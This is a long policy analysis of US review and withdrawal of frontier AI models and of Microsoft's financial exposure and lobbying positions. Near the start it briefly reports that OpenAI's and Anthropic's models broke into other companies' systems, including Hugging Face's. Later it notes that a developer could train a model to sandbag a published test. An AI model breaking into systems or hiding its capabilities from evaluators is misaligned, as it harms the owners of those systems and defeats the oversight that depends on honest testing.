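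The same sources said the framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly. The omission had become more pressing since July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had carried out three break-ins.

Secrecy may also weaken the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy too. By September, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), a coalition from left and right was calling for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's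 *The Many Open Questions* (2026) set out what outsiders could not find out about it.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's role was informal. It tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June and July, but the executive order never mentions CAISI. The closest it comes is requiring consultation with the Commerce Secretary through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body.

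CAISI relied instead on agreements with individual developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft had therefore accepted government testing of its models two months before Smith's interview.

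The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department had soon removed the announcement from its website, and that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. A person familiar with the matter later told Axios that CAISI had been told to take the page down while the White House worked out the executive order. The removal did not cancel the agreements, and CAISI went on testing models. But companies trying to learn how the government tests models could no longer read even the announcement on the department's site. The earlier agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

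By November the body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story about concerns for the centre's independence. A developer that receives a bad test result will want to know whether the testers reached it on technical grounds, and an informal reporting line to the White House makes that harder to establish.

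### The "morally binding" commitments of September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a published document that the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft did not sign.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to study the auditors' reports. The controls are meant to monitor what a model can do and how far it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means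 of enforcing it. The signatories allowed in the text that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

Dates followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
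- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and no date binds the auditors to finish their work.

These commitments address a different complaint from Smith's. They concern how a company supervises itself under its own "minimum standards." Even if an auditor found that a developer's controls worked perfectly, the developer would still not know whether officials would ask it to delay its next model. The accord does show that the administration was willing to publish some AI commitments, including a timetable.

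### What a developer could look up

The table shows the published position in July, when Smith gave his interview, and in December. The December column is based on the assumption that the framework stayed unpublished after Conner's mid-October article.

| Question | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threshold for a covered frontier model? | Agencies were still working on it; the order ties it to cyber ability | Unpublished; leaks describe only "state-of-the-art" closed models that pose national security risks |
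| What does the test contain? | Classified | Classified |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no limit on the wait for public release | No change in the published order |
| Who can be a trusted partner? | Only a general aim: secure innovation and stronger infrastructure security | No published criteria |
| On what grounds can officials refuse a release? | None, because officially they refuse nothing | None, for the same reason |
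| How can a developer appeal? | No procedure; the order creates no enforceable rights | No published procedure |

Little changed between the columns, even though agencies finished the framework in the meantime. In July the administration could fairly have told Smith that it was still writing the rules. After 1 August it had the rules and chose not to release them, which strengthened his criticism on transparency.

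### Is there a good case for secrecy?

The White House gave Semafor no reason for withholding the framework. The most obvious possible reason is to protect the cyber test. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, a developer could train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. Attackers might also learn from the tasks which weaknesses worry the government most. These are good reasons to classify the test, and critics of the framework largely accept them. A contributor to Tech Policy Press agrees that some technical detail should stay secret.

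They do not justify hiding everything else, because attackers would gain nothing useful from knowing which office a developer should call, how long a review may last or whether a company can ask for a second opinion. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code but don't disclose exactly what triggers an audit.

The threshold is a harder case, because a developer that knew it precisely could aim just below it. The Tech Policy Press article suggests a compromise: officials would keep their tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, and update it as models improve. Developers whose models exceeded the screen would know to expect a review. The screen would be wrong about some models, since a small model trained specially for hacking might need little computing power. But it would only have to show most developers when to contact officials, and the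 NSA could still make the final decision using its classified test.

Flexibility is a better argument for the administration. Models improve quickly, and a threshold fixed in June might cover the wrong ones by December. Informal review can also be fast. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days, and a fixed waiting period might easily have been longer. Officials can also correct their mistakes much faster than Congress could repeal a statute. In October they dropped a request that American developers not share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

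But the British case also illustrates Smith's complaint. The government had asked companies to keep their models from a close ally's testers, and news that it had changed its mind came from a newspaper. Officials could publish a dated version of the framework and still replace it a month later, but developers would at least know which version applied.

The administration's remaining defence is that none of this matters much if companies are free to refuse. Critics with very different politics doubt that they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Jessica Ji, an analyst at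 Georgetown University, similarly said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

There is some evidence for this, but not much. Anthropic declined a request in June and received an export-control order the same day, but the request concerned a model already on sale with a reported jailbreak, so it doesn't prove that a developer would suffer for skipping a review before launch. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July, apparently without any public dispute. Still, a cautious company will assume that refusing is risky. Agreeing is risky too, since the Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. A company that missed the August briefing has to choose without having seen the terms.

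## What Microsoft earns from OpenAI, Anthropic and its own models

Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, rents computers to both companies, owns shares in both, and builds competing models of its own. When officials restrict one frontier model, some parts of Microsoft lose money and others may gain it.

| Source of money | While a model is on sale | While officials withhold it |
|---|---|---|
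| Selling other developers' models through Foundry and the Copilot assistants | Customers pay by use or by subscription | Usage fees for that model stop; subscriptions continue |
| Renting computers to developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Developers pay to train and run models | Training goes on, but there are fewer users to serve |
| OpenAI's revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft part of its revenue | OpenAI earns less from the new model, though older ones still sell |
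| Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Their value rises with expected sales | Their value may fall |
| Microsoft's own models | Microsoft has no outside developer to pay | Customers of a restricted rival may switch to them |

Usage fees stop sooner than other revenue when a service is interrupted. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, attributes Azure revenue mainly to services that customers pay for as they use them. Microsoft is moving other products to usage fees too, starting with GitHub Copilot in June 2026 and Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, in July. An interruption therefore costs Microsoft money sooner than it did when customers paid only a fixed price per employee.

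### The terms with OpenAI

Under a 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The two companies revised other parts of their partnership on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced these terms:

- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud company. They still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.
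- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap.
- Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

OpenAI's rate stays at 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence.

The cap affects how much a delayed launch costs Microsoft. The announcement doesn't include the amount, but Particle News, a news aggregator, puts it at $38 billion. With a 20% share going to Microsoft, OpenAI would reach that after $190 billion of sales. If OpenAI would still reach the cap before 2030 despite a delay, Microsoft receives the same total later. Otherwise, Microsoft permanently loses its share of any sales lost to the delay.

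Microsoft also kept its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. The Polish technology site CentrumXP, summarising the annual report, values the stake at $135 billion and says Microsoft has paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised OpenAI. The stake would be worth about $228 billion at the $852 billion valuation Particle News gives for OpenAI's February fundraising.

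Microsoft is still a major partner and cloud provider of OpenAI, but it is no longer the only large one. OpenAI arranged to use Google's cloud in 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business became the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Amazon now sells OpenAI's models too, so a government delay to one of those models costs both companies sales.

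### How much of Microsoft's business depends on OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in its financial year to 30 June 2026, counting both Azure services and the revenue share, CentrumXP reports. OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of the year. In the next quarter, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion. That was more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI's share of Microsoft's total revenue rose from about 7% over the year to about 11% in that quarter.

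OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is much larger but harder to measure. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, relays an analysis of the company's filings that puts it at about 70%. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) gives Microsoft's last published total for AI, for the quarter to March, as more than $37 billion at an annual run rate, which is the current pace of sales extended over a year. Microsoft did not update the total in its July results, according to 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026). Any calculation of the share therefore has to compare a year of actual payments from OpenAI with a run rate, so 70% is a rough estimate.

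Microsoft's cloud business as a whole is less concentrated. Chief financial officer Amy Hood said on a July investor call that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue of more than $214 billion came from customers other than frontier model companies (Microsoft, 2026). Many of those customers use a frontier model and want a reliable supply whoever develops it, while OpenAI wants to release its next model quickly.

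### Anthropic as supplier, customer and investment

Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure. Anthropic's purchases were probably still small in the financial year that ended in June. OpenAI's $24.1 billion alone equals about 11% of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year, while all frontier model companies together account for only a little over 10% by Hood's figure.

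Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion paper gain on its investment in Anthropic for the quarter to 30 June, probably because investors had put a higher value on the company. Fable 5 was off the market for the last 18 days of that quarter, but the gain may have come before the June directive, so it doesn't show that investors ignored the shutdown.

Microsoft also uses Anthropic's models in its own products. It has added Claude to parts of its Copilot range, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), and GitHub Copilot offers programmers both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. On Foundry, the clothing company Levi Strauss uses both developers' models to build more than 1,000 specialised agents. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in July that the number of customers building with models from several providers had risen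 fivefold since the start of the year.

On the July call, Nadella promoted Microsoft's ability to switch between models, though he didn't mention Foundry's loss of Fable 5 in his prepared remarks. He said Microsoft's system offered "business continuity and resilience because every model is substitutable". Answering an analyst, he cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason "you can't depend on any one model".

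This sales pitch fits poorly with Smith's complaint. If customers could swap one model for another within minutes, the sudden loss of Fable 5 would have been only a nuisance, and businesses would have less need for rules that let them plan. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit suggests that switching is harder than Nadella implied, at least for a company that has built its platform on one model.

### Microsoft's own models

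Microsoft's AI division, led by Mustafa Suleyman, builds a family of models called MAI. Sweezy (2026) writes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that the revised partnership leaves Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. On the July call, Nadella cited more than a dozen new models for images, voice, transcription, coding and security, including the company's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1.

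Many of these models are meant to do common tasks cheaply. Nadella said that MAI-Code-1-Flash matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost. Programmers using it in GitHub Copilot could still use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for harder work. Microsoft also uses its OpenAI licence to cut costs. On an earlier call, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate its products and make them cheaper to run. So the in-house models reduce Microsoft's dependence on its suppliers, but it still needs those suppliers for the most capable systems.

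MAI-Cyber-1-Flash could bring Microsoft under the same government review as those suppliers. Nadella said the model outperformed Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost when it worked with Microsoft's "multi-agent security harness", which coordinates several AI agents. If he is right, within weeks of Smith's interview Microsoft was selling security tools that came near the unofficial "Mythos or above" threshold for review.

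Microsoft made the comparison itself, for the model and harness combined. The June executive order's threshold applies to models, so a classified test of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone might place it well below Mythos. Microsoft would then avoid the review even though its complete product was as capable as a model that required one. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials would count the harness.

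### Data centres and contracted orders

Microsoft spent $41 billion on data centres and other capital investment in the quarter to June 2026. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, below a forecast of more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (格隆汇, 2026) reported that Hood explained in October that some outside computing capacity had arrived late. In July she had put spending for calendar 2026 at about $175 billion, which was lower than her previous forecast only because an accounting change had moved some leases out of the total.

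Hood has told investors that Microsoft can adjust its spending, though Smith's remark that businesses can't plan without rules might seem to apply especially to a company spending this much. She said in July that if demand changed, "you just slow down" spending on short-lived equipment such as chips, which Microsoft orders relatively late. Such equipment made up about three-quarters of the September quarter's spending. Microsoft can also move its computers from one customer's work to another's. Hood called the infrastructure "pretty fungible" and said that demand still exceeded supply.

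If officials withdraw one model, Microsoft can probably sell much of the idle capacity to someone else. Its results are consistent with this. Azure revenue grew 43% in the June quarter and 48% in the September quarter, to $33.17 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). This growth is weak evidence about the June interventions because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and OpenAI's older models stayed available while it held back GPT-5.6.

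Microsoft has more at stake in its long contracts. Companies report the value of services that customers have signed up for but not yet received as "remaining performance obligation". Microsoft's commercial backlog rose from $368 billion in June 2025 to $678 billion a year later, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, and was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* results.

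OpenAI accounts for at least about a third of the June backlog. Hood said the backlog excluding OpenAI had grown by 25%. Even if none of the $368 billion backlog in June 2025 came from OpenAI, 25% growth would have taken it to only $460 billion. OpenAI must account for the remaining $218 billion, or more if the earlier total already included OpenAI contracts.

Those contracts protect Microsoft from a short delay, because OpenAI has to buy the computing even if its next model is late. A long delay is more dangerous, because OpenAI needs growing sales to pay for $250 billion of services, which 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed as planned in October. If reviews repeatedly kept OpenAI's best models off the market, Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, would eventually have to worry about being paid.

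But all the growth in the backlog between March and June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies. Many of them are ordinary businesses signing multi-year cloud contracts, and they have good reason to ask what happens if a model they use becomes unavailable.

### A worked example: losing a model for 18 days

The following example uses invented figures, not estimates for Fable 5, to show how the companies involved would share the losses from a withdrawal.

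A software company sells a contract-checking service that is built on a hosted model and brings in $20,000 a day. It pays a cloud company $4,000 a day for the model. The cloud company keeps $800 of that as commission and passes $3,200 to the model's developer. A rival model is available on the same cloud at the same price and commission. Switching to it takes eight days and $30,000 of extra staff time.

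The government then takes the original model off the market for 18 days. The software company loses $16,000 for each day without a working service, which is its lost income minus the fee it no longer pays. When the restriction ends, the company returns to the original model at no further cost. The figures for the cloud company and the developers are changes in revenue, before the cost of running the models.

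| Illustrative gain or loss | No notice; customer waits | No notice; customer switches | Eight days' notice; customer switches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software company | −$288,000 | −$158,000 | −$30,000 |
| Cloud company | −$14,400 | −$6,400 | $0 |
| Original developer | −$57,600 | −$57,600 | −$57,600 |
| Rival developer | $0 | +$32,000 | +$57,600 |

The customer has the most to lose, 20 times as much as the cloud company if it waits. Each day of notice, up to eight, saves the customer $16,000 and the cloud company $800. Notice saves the original developer nothing and may hurt it by helping customers find an alternative they decide to keep. A cloud company therefore has a clearer commercial reason than a developer to ask for notice, particularly if its customers blame it for the outage.

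Customers also benefit from knowing how long the restriction will last. If it starts without notice, switching costs the customer $158,000 in total, so waiting is cheaper for any outage shorter than about ten days. For an 18-day outage, switching is much cheaper. Customers couldn't make this calculation in June because Lutnick's order had no end date.

The numbers depend heavily on the eight days. If Nadella is right about substitution and switching takes one day, an outage without notice costs the customer $16,000 plus the staff time needed to switch. If the service relies on something that only the original model does well, the customer may have to wait out the outage, however long it lasts. The example also leaves out clients who cancel permanently, which could easily cost the customer more than the outage.

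Officials could reasonably refuse to give notice in an emergency. If they believe that criminals can use a model to attack hospitals, eight days' warning gives the criminals eight more days to use it and a reason to hurry. But officials could still publish how soon they must review an emergency order and what a developer must do to get it lifted, which would help customers decide whether to wait or switch. Officials have much less excuse for giving no notice of a planned review before launch.

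### Where Microsoft's interests conflict

Microsoft sells other companies' models, so it benefits from clear rules even if they are fairly demanding. Customers can keep using older models while a new one is reviewed before launch. Foundry customers would probably prefer a predictable 30-day review of every new model to a small chance of losing a model they already use overnight. Microsoft could also more easily promise continuity in its contracts if it knew the grounds on which a model could be withdrawn.

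As OpenAI's shareholder and supplier, Microsoft has more reason to favour light rules. A frontier developer may lead its rivals for only a few months, and a 30-day review of every model uses up part of that lead. OpenAI could reasonably prefer the informal process that delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days. Microsoft's 20% share, its stake and the $250 billion contract are all safer if OpenAI can release models quickly. Light rules would also suit Microsoft's own developers, especially if officials decided that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash needed a review.

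These interests overlap when rules are both clear and quick to apply, such as a published threshold with a short deadline for officials to respond. They conflict when clarity requires a formal approval system that takes longer than a few phone calls. Microsoft as a whole could still gain from such a system if it prevented sudden withdrawals, even as slower launches reduced OpenAI's sales.

A restriction on one supplier creates a different conflict. When Fable 5 disappeared, a Foundry customer could switch to an OpenAI model or one of Microsoft's own MAI models without leaving Foundry. Microsoft might earn more from that customer, because it presumably passes much of the price of Claude to Anthropic, whereas it no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share and owes no outside developer for a MAI model. If the customer bought directly from OpenAI instead, Microsoft would still receive its 20%, at least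 until OpenAI reached the cap.

Microsoft would lose in other ways. Its stake in Anthropic could fall in value, Anthropic might need less computing from Azure, and Foundry would be less attractive without one of the best models. Some customers would also conclude from Claude's example that any hosted American model could become unavailable, including OpenAI's. A rare, short restriction on Anthropic might therefore cost Microsoft little or even help it, but repeated restrictions on several developers would leave it with fewer good substitutes to sell.

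## Why foreign customers' trust matters to Microsoft

Customers outside the United States provided almost half of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026. In the last weeks of that year, they learned that one letter from the US government could take a leading AI model off the market worldwide. Smith argued in July that the government and American technology companies now had to prove that access to their systems would be reliable.

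### The case for "technology assurance"

Smith says buyers abroad need "technology assurance", which he described to Nolan as "both access to markets and access to supply". Access to markets means that foreign governments let American companies compete for their business, and access to supply means that customers can keep using what they have bought. Smith said the two go together, presumably because a country has little reason to keep its market open to sellers whose government may stop deliveries. He gave no details in the interview of what an assurance would contain.

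Microsoft had already used this argument in February 2025, when Smith objected to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule restricted American companies' AI data centres in countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India. Thurrott's *Microsoft Calls on U.S. to Ease AI Export Restrictions* quotes his warning that customers there feared "an insufficient supply of critical American AI technology". Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a ‘strategic misstep’ in global AI race* (2025) reports that he also wrote that Beijing was using the rules to argue that countries could not rely on the United States.

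Smith's historical example is telecommunications. In *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025), an interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank whose board he sits on, he said Chinese companies had used subsidies to drive American and European makers of phone network equipment almost entirely out of Africa. The example shows that the United States can lose a technology market it pioneered, but not that doubts about supply drive customers away.

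His claim that people "will not buy" is probably too strong in the short run, because many buyers have few alternatives. Three American companies take around 85% of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to *Sovereign AI* (2026), a report by the Canadian bank RBC. Over several years, buyers have more choice, particularly if their governments pay for alternatives.

### How foreign politicians read the order

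One French politician compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the tanker route out of the Persian Gulf. The British member of Parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). In France, politicians who agree on little else were alarmed. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, lists the far-right leader Jordan Bardella, who urged support for the French AI developer Mistral, and the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

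President Emmanuel Macron was more measured at the G7 summit in Evian. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist", WOKV reported.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the argument that is hardest for Microsoft to answer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A country that relies on one AI model is in trouble if that model fails for any reason, even a good one. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) reports that he said "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" on 14 June, on his way to the summit, but added that it would be a mistake to accept the situation and fail to diversify. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, who used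 to run a central bank, likened dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis.

Although some wanted less American AI, The National (2026) reported that European leaders were expected to use the summit to lobby for Europe to become a trusted partner of the United States, which would give them access to frontier models.

### What governments did about sovereign AI

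Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should control the models, computers and data it depends on, so that no foreign government can withdraw them. The June directive made the idea more popular, but governments had already taken many practical steps toward it.

The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. One of its proposed laws is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The package sets a target of €422 billion of investment over a decade, though Nolan reported that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. The package would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts and leave the rest open to all suppliers, including Microsoft. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package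 "very feeble".

When Carney presented Canada's AI strategy on 4 June, he was already saying that the country depended too much on foreign suppliers (Newsday, 2026). Nolan reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands had removed Microsoft from public-sector infrastructure, but gives no figures for the business it lost. Some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026).

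Clearer American rules would remove only one of several reasons for these policies. Europeans also cite tariffs and Trump's demand for Greenland, and some want an AI industry of their own.

Microsoft's main argument against sovereignty is about cyberattacks. In February 2026, Smith warned that governments might try to keep everything under their own control, when "the only defence that will work is a collective defence", Gamble reports in *Collective defence crucial to tackling 'weaponised AI', says Microsoft's Brad Smith*. Four months later, the directive cut off allied countries' security teams from the most capable defensive tools without warning, which made relying on a collective defence look riskier.

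### Microsoft's business and promises abroad

Microsoft received $161.0 billion of its $331.8 billion in revenue from outside the United States, according to its annual report. The US figure of $170.8 billion presumably includes $24.1 billion from OpenAI, without which foreign revenue would have exceeded US revenue. No foreign country provided more than 10% of revenue, so losing one government's business would hurt Microsoft much less than a general loss of confidence among foreign customers.

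These sales include Xbox games and Windows licences, which a restriction on an AI model would not affect. But a government that decides it cannot rely on American suppliers may replace its office software and cloud services as well as its AI.

Microsoft has also committed a lot of capital abroad. Its subsidiaries outside the United States held $175.2 billion of its $475.5 billion of long-lived assets in June. In February it pledged to invest $50 billion in AI in the Global South, a sum Smith called "not nearly enough" (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*).

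Smith made his main promises to Europe in an April 2025 speech in Brussels. Microsoft would "promptly and vigorously" contest any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, including in court, Fortune reported. If it seemed to be losing, European partners could use computer code stored in Switzerland to keep services running. Microsoft also promised to expand its European data centre capacity by 40% over two years. It would work with European companies and governments on the expansion, which Smith said would support "sovereign" cloud data centres, according to the Atlantic Council. A sovereign cloud gives a country or a local operator more control over its data and services.

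None of these promises would have kept Fable 5 available. Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic, and Azure kept running, so Microsoft had no order to contest. Microsoft would also have needed Anthropic's agreement to store the model in Switzerland. Even a copy in a sovereign data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence, because the order also covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

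Smith's position is a little awkward. He had promised Europeans that Microsoft would go to court to fight an order to stop its cloud services, but he endorsed an order that stopped one of the most capable products on that cloud. The two positions are consistent if the promise covers only the infrastructure, but a customer who bought Azure mainly to use Claude might not have noticed that limit.

### The European decision on Azure

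On 8 December 2026 the EU named Azure and Amazon's cloud as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services covered by the act. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, businesses depend heavily on the two clouds, and proprietary technical features make it difficult to switch. The Commission says both companies' large AI investments reinforce these advantages.

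Microsoft has six months to comply. It will have to make it easier for customers to move their data and switch between software services offered through its cloud, and could face fines of up to 10% of global turnover, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. Based on last year's revenue, the maximum fine would be about $33 billion. B.T.'s *EU strammer kursen over for Microsoft og Amazons cloudtjenester* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon both criticised the decision.

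The Commission opened its investigations in November 2025, seven months before the Anthropic shutdown, and based its findings on competition, so its decision was not a response to the shutdown. But the decision makes trust more valuable to Microsoft, because if leaving Azure becomes easier, more customers who worry about American supply will be able to leave.

### Did Europe misread the order?

Like Smith, Marc Benioff of Salesforce approved of the block and believed that Europeans had mistaken a security measure for a hostile one. According to Nolan, Benioff said this to an audience in Geneva hours before Smith's remarks. But Smith added that American suppliers still had a problem to solve.

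Benioff also had foreign customers to reassure. Two days before the interview appeared, Salesforce (2026) announced plans to invest $1 billion in Switzerland over five years. Benioff was also co-chairing the new AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include Smith and several government ministers (Carey, 2026).

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes who has no product to sell, makes the fullest case for this reading, on much the same grounds as Smith. He also calls nationality a poor proxy for dangerous use, since the order shut out a French specialist defending critical infrastructure but did not address an American criminal.

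Washington's motive does matter to a buyer trying to guess what will happen next. If Washington had wanted to hurt foreigners, any trade dispute might lead to another shutdown. If it only wanted a dangerous model off the market, another shutdown would require another security scare, and American customers would press to have the shutdown lifted quickly.

That second reassurance may not last. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If Anthropic can tell which users are foreign next time, the same kind of order could cut them off and leave Americans connected. That would have the effect Europeans feared in June, whatever officials intended.

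### What a foreign buyer would need besides published rules

Buyers could learn from published rules what might trigger a withdrawal, but the rules would not prevent one. If a clear, public rule had allowed officials to withdraw any model with a serious jailbreak, Fable 5 might still have been withdrawn on 12 June, and a hospital using it would have needed a replacement by the next morning.

The United States has tried before to win back foreign trust by being more open. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance alarmed customers of American technology companies. The Obama administration declassified many documents, appointed independent experts to review its practices and added safeguards for foreigners. Companies published figures showing how few requests for data they received. Distrust lasted anyway, and the EU's highest court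 has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States. Kerry still recommends transparency, along with legislation by Congress, but his own example suggests that transparency restores trust slowly and only in part.

Advance notice of a suspension would help buyers more directly. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) opens by stressing that the suspension came "without prior notice". Officials could tell allied governments confidentially to avoid warning attackers, and those governments could prepare their hospitals and banks.

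An exemption for existing users would have kept those hospitals connected, but it would also have kept access open to any hacker who had signed up in Fable 5's first three days. A safer exemption would cover only organisations that officials had already checked. Lutnick allowed something similar for Mythos 5, but only after two weeks, and he could change the list of organisations whenever he liked. Foreign buyers would benefit more from a list agreed before an emergency, with published conditions for removing an organisation.

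A treaty would be the firmest commitment, though governments would probably insist on an exception for national security, which was Lutnick's ground for acting. In the CSIS interview, Smith suggested modeling a treaty on the "123 Agreements", under which the United States exports civilian nuclear technology to more than 50 countries. He said they ensure that buyers do not make bombs or divert material elsewhere. Because the buyer makes these promises, they mainly reassure Washington. They might make Washington less likely to cut off a country that had signed such an agreement, but in June the alleged fault was in Fable 5's safeguards, which no customer could have repaired.

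Smith asked for none of these protections in the July interview. They are also absent from The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), which describes Microsoft's December plan for compulsory checks on cloud customers and a law that would let officials pause deployments. Microsoft's proposal that countries recognise one another's approvals would mostly help with market access. The power to pause could even make supply less certain, because officials could stop a model without stretching export law. Foreign customers might still prefer such a law to export controls, since a law aimed at dangerous models would not need to sort users by nationality.

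## The rules Microsoft asked for, from 2023 to December 2026

Smith had been asking for a federal law on powerful AI since 2023, long before Commerce turned to export controls, though his requests have varied in strength. In May 2023 he proposed licences for the most capable models. In the July 2026 interview he asked for better government tools, assessment before release and a light touch, but offered no legal text. On 8 December 2026 he asked Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let officials stop a release.

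### The 2023 blueprint

Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* lists the blueprint's main proposals, including licences for powerful foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies can adapt to many tasks) and "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure.

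A new government agency would have issued the licences. In *How Do We Best Govern AI?*, his foreword to the blueprint, Smith divided responsibility among the companies that build models, those that run the data centres and those that turn models into products. Existing courts and regulators would deal with most products, such as a bank's lending software. The new agency would focus on the most capable models and the data centres behind them. Cloud companies would also have to know who their customers were, an idea that reappeared in the December plan.

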